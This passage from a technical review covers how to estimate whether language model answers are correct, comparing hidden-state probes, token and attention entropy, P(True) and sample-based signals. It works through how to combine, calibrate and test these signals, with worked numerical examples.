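| Register | 0.095 |
| Dataset: MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| Dataset: MedMCQA | 0.21 |

On MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions, the AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.60. Rewriting 100 of the questions in MedQA's format barely changed the AUROC (0.559 against 0.561), so format does not explain the failure. The researchers suspect the cause is how the exam writers wrote the wrong options, but they did not test this directly. They may have underestimated the fall for register, because they chose the best layer for each style using that style's test questions. Under other selection rules, the fall ranged from 0.080 to 0.160.

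Across the registers, the probe beat token entropy by 0.13 to 0.31 and self-consistency by 0.06 to 0.11. Self-consistency was the share of three sampled replies that agreed with the greedy one. The strongest output-side signal was P(True), the model's own verdict on the answer:

P(True) = p("yes") / (p("yes") + p("no"))

The probe beat P(True) by 0.05 and 0.04 on the two smaller models, but the methods were about equal on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. On these larger models, P(True) also dropped less than the probe when the register changed. P(True) needs no labels, so the probe's main advantage on the larger models is that it works before the model writes anything.

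Entropy did poorly partly because of the task. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 for one answer and 0.05 for another, it is confident that the first is right and the second is wrong, but the entropy is 0.20 nats in both cases. A model that judged every answer correctly and confidently would have low entropy on all of them, so entropy would be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The comparison is weaker evidence about using entropy to judge an answer the model wrote itself. It also covers only the registers, so it doesn't show whether the probe would still beat P(True) on MedMCQA.

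### Entropy of attention

Attention entropy measures how widely an attention head spreads its attention over earlier tokens, while output entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the next token. Either can be high when the other is low. For example, a head can attend to a single word while the model spreads its probability over ten possible next words. The final hidden state at one position doesn't determine the attention weights, so the proof that output entropy is redundant given that state doesn't apply to attention entropy.

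Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, measured the spread of a head's weights p₁, p₂ and so on as

spread = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

The spread of a head's attention weights is 0.18 for weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.50 for two equal weights. It also measures how strongly the weights would react to small changes in the scores behind them. The researchers averaged the spread over the tokens of a section, such as the question or the answer, to get one number per head. They propose that training has settled the heads with narrow attention, so an answer that relies on widely spread attention is less likely to be grounded in the training data.

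Logistic regressions trained on up to 30,000 examples per dataset did equally well with attention entropy and hidden states when tested on the same dataset, with AUROCs of 0.867 and 0.868. On other datasets, the attention probe's AUROC fell by 0.131 and the hidden-state probe's by 0.299. Averaging attention entropy over all heads, without training, gave 0.736, about as good as the transferred attention probe. Token entropy, also without training, averaged 0.646.

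The paper also gives an AUROC of 0.739 for the transferred hidden-state probe, which is hard to reconcile with the loss of 0.299, since 0.868 − 0.299 = 0.569. Token entropy, which needs no labels, beats the transferred probe if 0.569 is right but does clearly worse if 0.739 is right.

### Entropy traces on unseen benchmarks

Averaging an answer's token entropies discards their order and distribution. In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) kept more of this information by describing each answer with eleven statistics of its token entropies, including the mean, maximum, sum, standard deviation and several percentiles. They computed the entropies from only the 20 most likely tokens. A small classifier used these statistics to estimate the probability that the answer was right, and averaging these probabilities gave an estimate of the model's accuracy on a whole benchmark.

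They tested nine models on ten mathematics and science benchmarks. For each model, they trained on every possible set of one to four benchmarks and estimated accuracy on the rest. The table gives the median error for three models, where an error of 0.10 means the estimate was off by ten percentage points.

| Model | 1 training benchmark | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
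| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

More varied training data also helped. Training on one easy and one very hard benchmark gave an error of 0.03 for Phi-3.5-Mini and 0.07 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.06 and 0.11 for two benchmarks of intermediate difficulty. For Qwen3 8B, the error was still 0.12 with the easy and very hard pair.

A classifier could estimate accuracy on a benchmark correctly without telling right answers from wrong ones, by giving every answer the same probability. Answer length may also explain part of the result. The sum of the entropies was often the best single statistic, with an AUROC of 0.914 for GPT-OSS 20B on the MATH benchmark, compared with 0.774 for the mean. The sum grows with the number of tokens, and models may write more on problems they fail to solve.

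*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) used entropy to predict how hard a task would be before any agent attempted it. The 5,230 tasks came from 17 benchmarks for AI agents, in areas such as programming and web navigation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a reasoning trace for each task, and Qwen3-8B-Base, which never attempted the tasks, read the traces and supplied the token entropies. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty within a benchmark, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relationship.

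| Features | Tasks from known benchmarks | Tasks from an unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the task description | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Text embedding of the reasoning trace | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All features, with entropies from five models | 0.399 | 0.225 |

Entropy kept about 70% of its correlation on unseen benchmarks, while the embedding, a vector representing the text's meaning, kept only 16%. This fits the argument about variance and misleading cues, but the embedding comes from a separate text model, not the agent's hidden states. Entropy was also only slightly better than the length of the description on unseen benchmarks. The full set of features lost more than entropy did but still predicted difficulty best, so a small loss under shift is not enough reason to choose a signal.

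### When entropy fails under shift

After some changes in the data, entropy no longer indicates whether an answer is correct. If a system starts supplying web pages with each question, and a page wrongly names Sydney as Australia's capital, the model may copy the error with very low entropy, so entropy misses it. If users start asking open questions such as "Name a city in Australia", entropy rises because many answers are right, and good answers get flagged as likely errors.

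Output scores can even rank answers worse than chance. In the medical experiment, token entropy had an average AUROC of 0.46 for Llama-3-8B. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro used the average negative log-probability as a sign of error for GPT-OSS 20B on school mathematics and found an AUROC of 0.33, so wrong answers tended to have higher token probabilities than correct ones. In the tests of attention entropy, token entropy had an average AUROC of 0.58 on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, not much better than chance.

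Even if entropy still ranks answers well after the data change, the old threshold may no longer work. A limit of 0.5 nats that suits one-word answers could reject most full sentences, whose entropy partly reflects the choice of wording. Probes have the same problem. For one of the medical models, the probe score that best separated right from wrong answers ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the register, so a threshold set on textbook questions could accept or reject nearly everything in a clinical note.

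## How should a combined uncertainty estimator be built?

An estimator that treats overlapping signals as separate evidence becomes overconfident. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and a probe and an entropy score each imply that one particular answer has an 80% chance of being right. Odds of 80 to 20 are 4 to 1, so each signal has log-odds of ln 4 = 1.39. Adding them gives

1.39 + 1.39 = 2.77

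or odds of 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. This would be correct if the two signals were independent among right answers and among wrong ones. But if the probe has merely recovered the entropy from the hidden state, the second signal brings no new evidence and the chance is still 80%. An operator who accepts answers above 90% would accept this one, and would be wrong about one in five like it.

A logistic regression fitted to both signals together avoids the error. With a and b for the two log-odds, it estimates

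log-odds of a right answer = w₀ + w₁a + w₂b

If the two signals, a and b, are always equal, their fitted weights add up to 1, and a penalty on large weights makes each one 0.5. If the signals are independent given whether the answer is correct, each fitted weight is 1.

Partial overlap between the signals causes subtler problems. In case A above, the entropy signal E provides no information beyond the probe score P. The last column below comes from adding the log-odds that P and E imply separately, then subtracting the log-odds of the overall 70% accuracy once, because the sum counts it twice.

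| Group | Share of answers | True accuracy | Estimate from adding log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 40% | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| P high, E low | 10% | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| P low, E high | 10% | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Both low | 40% | 0.50 | 0.37 |

All four estimates are wrong, but the AUROC is still 0.74, the same as for P alone. This is because E only reorders answers with the same P, and the new order is unrelated to whether they are right. A researcher who looked only at AUROC would miss the problem. A fitted regression would give E a weight of zero.

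### Adding, multiplying and learning

The simplest way to combine scores is to average them. The open-source toolkit *UQLM* (2025) does this with default, user-chosen, or data-tuned weights. Two estimates of 80% average to 80%, which is right if they are duplicates but too low if they are independent, in which case the combined estimate should be 94%. Duplicates can also distort an average by outweighing other evidence. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty scores for automatic grading, found strong correlations among scores that rely on the frequencies of the sampled answers. If three such scores are 0.9 and a probe gives 0.3, the plain average is 0.75, compared with 0.60 if only one of the three is included.

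Medina and colleagues' GLU score instead multiplies token-level uncertainty by one plus the geometric entropy of the hidden states. They argue that addition treats geometric entropy as a fixed offset and so can't isolate confident errors, and they report that multiplication did better in their tests. But addition seems better suited to catching confident errors. For example, suppose a confident error has a token-level uncertainty of 0.05 and a geometric entropy of 0.9, while a right answer has 0.30 and 0.2. Multiplying gives the error 1.9 × 0.05 = 0.095 and the right answer 1.2 × 0.30 = 0.36, so the error is ranked as less uncertain. Adding gives 0.95 and 0.50, so the error is ranked as more uncertain. Multiplication is more attractive when there are no labels, because changing the units of the token-level score doesn't affect the ranking. With labels, a logistic regression on the logarithms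 of both factors includes the product as a special case and can also find better weights.

A learned combination should be compared fairly with the individual scores it uses. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) fits one calibration model to three confidence scores together with the length of the student's response and a measure of how much responses differ in meaning, then refits it without that measure. It also calibrates each confidence score separately by the same procedure, so the combination can't perform better merely because it is the only calibrated estimator.

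Logistic regression is a sensible first choice, especially with few labels. On MedicalQA, where the training data contained few correct answers, Phillips and colleagues found that a small neural network had a lower AUROC than logistic regression in all 12 comparisons.

With tens of thousands of labels, a network can instead use all the signals at every token, and might learn, for example, that entropy matters more at a name than at a comma. Liu, Tang and Tung compared one such network with their selected combination of three networks that each used a different subset of the signals. The combination's AUROC was up to 0.011 higher for answers from memory and 0.004 to 0.019 higher for answers with passages. Combining all fifteen networks took more computation and was no better overall.

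### What the estimator should predict

Before fitting the estimator, the operator has to decide what counts as a right answer and which responses the estimator will judge. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) includes a cybersecurity task in which a response qualifies only if it names an entry that wasn't in the prompt from either ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques, or CWE, a catalogue of software weaknesses. In its multiple-choice task, the answer must reduce to a letter from A to D. An estimator trained on qualifying responses has no basis for judging the others, so the operator needs a separate rule for them, such as always sending them to a person.

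Strict labelling can also make the problem look easier than it is. Liu, Tang and Tung had a larger model judge every answer with three prompts and kept only the answers on which all three verdicts agreed. In a blind check of 100 answers, human labels matched the model's on 98, so the labels are reliable. But the discarded answers probably include the ambiguous ones, which users will still receive.

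### A strong output-side baseline

The next step is to fit a regression on the cheapest output-side signals. A weak baseline makes every later addition look better than it is. Baghaei Potraghloo, Heidari Sorkhehdizaj and colleagues (2026), in *Free Lunch Uncertainty*, show how much these signals can achieve without hidden states. They used a decoding method that writes 32 candidate answers in parallel. After each block of tokens, if a few candidates have most of the weight, it duplicates the promising ones and drops others. Their main score adds up an entropy over the steps of the answer:

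score = Σₜ 2 ln( average over candidates of Σᵢ √pᵢ )

For one candidate, each term is the Rényi entropy of order 1/2, which gives more weight to unlikely tokens than Shannon entropy does. If the token probabilities are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, their square roots sum to 1.64, so the term is 2 ln 1.64 = 0.99 nats, compared with a Shannon entropy of 0.90 nats.

On 500 competition mathematics problems from MATH500, the Rényi score alone had an AUROC of 0.844 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A logistic regression that also included mean token entropy, the answer's log-probability and the agreement between candidates reached 0.878. Adding the Rényi score to those three signals raised the AUROC in all eight combinations of model and dataset, by 0.001 to 0.023. The output-side signals are therefore not fully redundant with each other, but the experiment can't show whether any of them would improve a hidden-state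 probe.

Part of the gain from 0.844 to 0.878 may come from answer length, because a regression given both the sum and the mean of the entropies can roughly estimate length. The choice between sum and mean also matters a great deal. On MATH500, the summed Shannon entropy had an AUROC of 0.821 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and dividing by length reduced it to 0.699. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the division reduced it from 0.866 to 0.390, well below chance, while length alone reached 0.852. On GSM8K, the mean did better than the sum for two of the four models. A baseline should therefore include the sum, the mean and the length. Otherwise, a probe that only recovers answer length may appear to add information about correctness.

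### Adding the probe and testing further signals

The regression that combines the probe with the baseline should learn from probe scores on questions the probe was not trained on. Otherwise it relies too heavily on the probe, as probably happened in the work of Phillips and colleagues. Cross-fitting avoids this. The operator divides the training questions into five parts, trains a probe on four, scores the fifth, and repeats this for each part, so that every question has a score from a probe that was not trained on it. The operator then fits the regression using these scores and retrains the probe on all the training questions for use.

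All data must be split by question, so that repeated answers, paraphrases and altered versions of a question stay together. In Liu, Tang and Tung's data for answers with passages, each question appears once with the original passage and once with a rewritten one. If the two versions fell on different sides of the split, a probe could score well by recognising the question. Liu, Tang and Tung therefore assigned each question permanently to one side.

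A further signal should stay only if it lowers the log-loss on held-out questions by more than sampling error. For each question i, let dᵢ be the log-loss without the signal minus the log-loss with it. Then

gain = average of dᵢ,  standard error = s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of questions. If s is 0.2 nats, 1,000 questions give a standard error of 0.0063, so a gain of 0.010 is only 1.6 standard errors and could easily be chance. With 4,000 questions, the same gain would be 3.2 standard errors. If there are several answers per question, the operator should average their differences first, because they are not independent.

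Trying many combinations also makes it easier to pick one that scored well by luck. Fifteen networks can form 455 groups of three, and the group that scores best on the validation data will usually look better than it is. Adding one signal at a time limits the search, and Liu, Tang and Tung found that this picked a group at or near the top of the full ranking. The chosen group should still be tested on questions that weren't used to choose it.

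### Calibration after fusion

A combined estimate can be miscalibrated even when both of its inputs are calibrated. In the opening example, both signals can be perfectly calibrated at 80%, but adding their log-odds gives the wrong confidence if they are redundant, and so does averaging them if they are independent. The combined estimate should therefore be calibrated itself, on answers that were not used to train the probe or the combining model.

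One common method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers:

new log-odds = α + β × old log-odds

Isotonic regression is more flexible than Platt scaling and fits a step function that never falls as the score rises. If equal numbers of answers score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and these groups are right 55%, 70% and 60% of the time, it merges the last two groups and gives both a probability of 65%. Platt scaling with a positive β can't change the AUROC, but isotonic regression can change it slightly by creating ties. With few calibration answers, Platt scaling is safer because it fits fewer parameters. Liu, Tang and Tung fitted one isotonic regression for answers from memory and another for answers with passages. They used the same validation questions they had already used to choose their networks, so the probabilities may be slightly optimistic.

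A new signal can improve calibration without changing the AUROC. Suppose a model always chooses between "yes" and "no", and the gap between the two logits is 1, 2 or 3 equally often.

| Gap | Entropy (nats) | True accuracy | Regression on the gap | Regression on gap and entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

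Both regressions put the three groups in the same order, so they have the same AUROC. But an operator with a threshold of 70% would accept the middle group under the first regression and reject it under the second. Entropy is redundant given the gap and only lets the regression change the shape of its curve, so isotonic regression on the gap alone would have produced the same result. The operator should therefore calibrate the estimators with and without a signal equally carefully before deciding whether to keep it.

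### Testing at the required error rate

The final test should use the error rate that the application can tolerate. Phillips and colleagues used the most permissive threshold that met each target on their 150 tuning questions, but that is too few for strict targets. If 40 answers pass the threshold and 2 are wrong, the observed error rate is 5%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.6% to 17%. Even with no errors, it takes 59 accepted answers to rule out an error rate of 5% with 95% confidence, and 299 to rule out 1%. These figures assume a threshold fixed in advance. Choosing the most permissive one that meets the target biases the estimated error rate downward.

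AUROC does not reliably predict performance on this test. For Ministral on BioASQ, adding the probe to semantic entropy lowered the AUROC from 0.811 to 0.791 but slightly reduced the average gap between target and actual error rates, from 0.071 to 0.061. For Gemma on MedicalQA, the same combination had the best AUROC of any method (0.789), but its average gap was 0.657. The researchers scored complete abstention by the model's overall error rate, so a gap this large suggests that the combination accepted no answers at any target.

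The operator should repeat the test, with the threshold unchanged, on a subject, dataset or style absent from training, because both probes and entropy can fail there. A text-only classifier is a useful comparison. Liu, Tang and Tung found that such classifiers came within a few points of their detector on familiar datasets but did much worse than it on the hardest new ones. If a probe's performance drops as much as the text classifier's, the probe has probably learned similar surface cues.

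### Other uses of entropy

Even when entropy is useless as an extra input, it might help a probe find the right hidden states. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, used an uncertainty score to choose tokens and averaged the hidden states at those positions before training the probe. Their score isn't Shannon entropy. With a₁ to a_K for the K highest logits at a position, it is

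uncertainty = K / Σₖ (aₖ + 1)

For K = 2, logits of 20 and 18 give a score of 2/40 = 0.05, while 40 and 38 give 2/80 = 0.025. The softmax probabilities are the same in both cases, so the score depends on the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. The researchers interpret a higher level as stronger evidence. But adding a constant to every logit leaves the next-token training loss unchanged, so training doesn't directly tie the level to evidence.

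Averaging other tokens with the last one had mixed results compared with probing the last token alone. It raised the AUROC on all three datasets for Fanar1-9B, an Arabic and English model, by 0.026 to 0.043. It lowered the AUROC on all three for Qwen2.5-7B, by 0.004 to 0.033, and for Gemma3-12B it helped slightly on two and hurt on the third. The average change over the nine comparisons is almost zero. Zhou and colleagues recommend using high-uncertainty tokens, but according to the labels in their figure, one of the best variants averaged the five least uncertain tokens with the last one. Averaging the same number of random tokens would show whether choosing tokens by uncertainty helps.

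Entropy might also indicate how far to trust a probe. In *Response Uncertainty and Probe Modeling*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked six models for facts such as the year a historical figure died, typically 20 times per item. They sorted the items by how much the answers varied, divided the list into overlapping segments, and trained a separate probe on each to predict the true value. Probes fitted worse where answers varied more, with rank correlations between −0.67 and −0.99. Because the segments overlap, this trend looks smoother than it would with independent samples. The researchers also found that uncertain answers depended on more entries of the hidden state. In one test, the probe needed the top 40% of entries for uncertain items but only the top 20% for stable ones.

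These probes predicted years and places, not correctness, and the likely cause is that models know little about obscure people, which affects the answers and the hidden states alike. Still, the finding suggests a testable addition to the combining regression, a product of the probe's log-odds a and the entropy E:

log-odds = w₀ + w₁a + w₂E + w₃aE

If low entropy is coded as 0 and high entropy as 1, with w₁ = 1, w₃ = −0.5 and the other weights zero, a probe estimate of 90% stays at 90% when entropy is low and drops to 75% when it is high.

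Entropy can also be used to choose which problems get more computation. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues first ran each MATH500 problem with 8 candidates, then reran the problems with the highest entropy using 64. Rerunning 60% of the problems matched the average accuracy of using 64 candidates throughout, with 27.5% fewer candidates. Their headline reduction of 34.2% comes from picking the best percentage to rerun separately for each of three runs, which an operator couldn't do in advance.

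### Where to find less redundant information

A signal is more likely to add information to a probe if it comes from a computation the probe has not read. The most common source is several sampled answers. In Liu, Tang and Tung's tests on TriviaQA questions answered from memory, the best score from ten extra samples had an AUROC of 0.921, compared with 0.874 for their detector, which reads a single pass. On Natural Questions with passages, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.561, compared with 0.896 for the detector, perhaps because the passage led all the samples to the same answer. Liu, Tang and Tung did not test combining the detector with the sample-based scores. The samples should also be independent. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues' 32 candidates often shared their opening tokens after duplication, and agreement between them was a weak signal on MATH500, with AUROCs between 0.547 and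 0.696.

A second model may have information that the first lacks. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) raised the average AUROC over eight datasets from 0.617 to 0.718 by combining variation within one model with disagreement between models. The gain ranged from 0.008 on one dataset to 0.361 on CoQA, and the comparison did not include a hidden-state probe. Two models trained on similar text can also learn the same errors.

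Retrieved evidence can change both the answer and its uncertainty. Liu, Tang and Tung built a system that answers from memory, accepts the answer if its calibrated probability is at least 60%, and otherwise searches Wikipedia and tries again, up to four times. When Qwen3.5-9B was given passages, their selected detector still included one network that read the model's first pass, before it saw any passages. But the best detector without that network had an AUROC at most 0.006 lower, and the pattern did not hold for Gemma 4.

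Evidence given to a model can also make it confidently wrong. Zhou and colleagues had a second model rewrite passages to contain plausible errors, then looked at questions that the first model mostly answered correctly without a passage but mostly got wrong with a false one. The uncertainty score was generally lower for the wrong answers. A check against a source that the model wasn't given is therefore less likely to repeat its mistake.

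### Labels, computation and access

| Signal | Correctness labels needed to rank answers | Extra computation per answer | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the answer | none | none | probabilities of the chosen tokens |
| Token entropy | none | almost none | full or highest token probabilities |
| P(True) | none | one short query | probabilities of "yes" and "no" |
| Discrete semantic entropy | none | several answers and their grouping | text |
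| Second model's verdict | none | at least one pass of that model | text |
| Semantic entropy probe | none, but sampled answers for training | almost none | hidden states |
| Correctness probe | hundreds or more | almost none | hidden states |

An operator needs some labelled answers to convert any signal in the table into a calibrated probability, so "label-free" applies only to ranking. The extra compute a signal requires also depends on what the system already does. Mishra and colleagues read P(True) and the probe's hidden state from the same prompt in their medical tests, so P(True) required no additional query. The Rényi score adds almost no compute for an operator who already decodes with 32 candidates, but a lot for one who would otherwise generate a single answer.

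Many commercial interfaces expose only the most likely tokens. That is often enough for entropy. Let H_top be the sum of −p ln p over the k visible tokens and r the probability left for the other V − k tokens in the vocabulary. The full entropy H then lies between

H_top − r ln r  and  H_top − r ln r + r ln(V − k)

If r is 0.02 and the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, the range is 0.24 nats wide. If r is 0.001, it is about 0.01 nats wide. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that their score still beat log-probability in all seven settings they tested when computed from only the 100 most likely tokens. It also did so with only 10, although the advantage was smaller.

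If an interface exposes no probabilities, the operator can still compare sampled answers, ask a second model, or ask the answering model to state its confidence in words. The answering model's hidden states are also unavailable, so the operator can't train a probe on them. The operator could instead give the question and the answer to an open-weight model and use a probe on its hidden states to estimate correctness, but those states don't determine the answering model's entropy.
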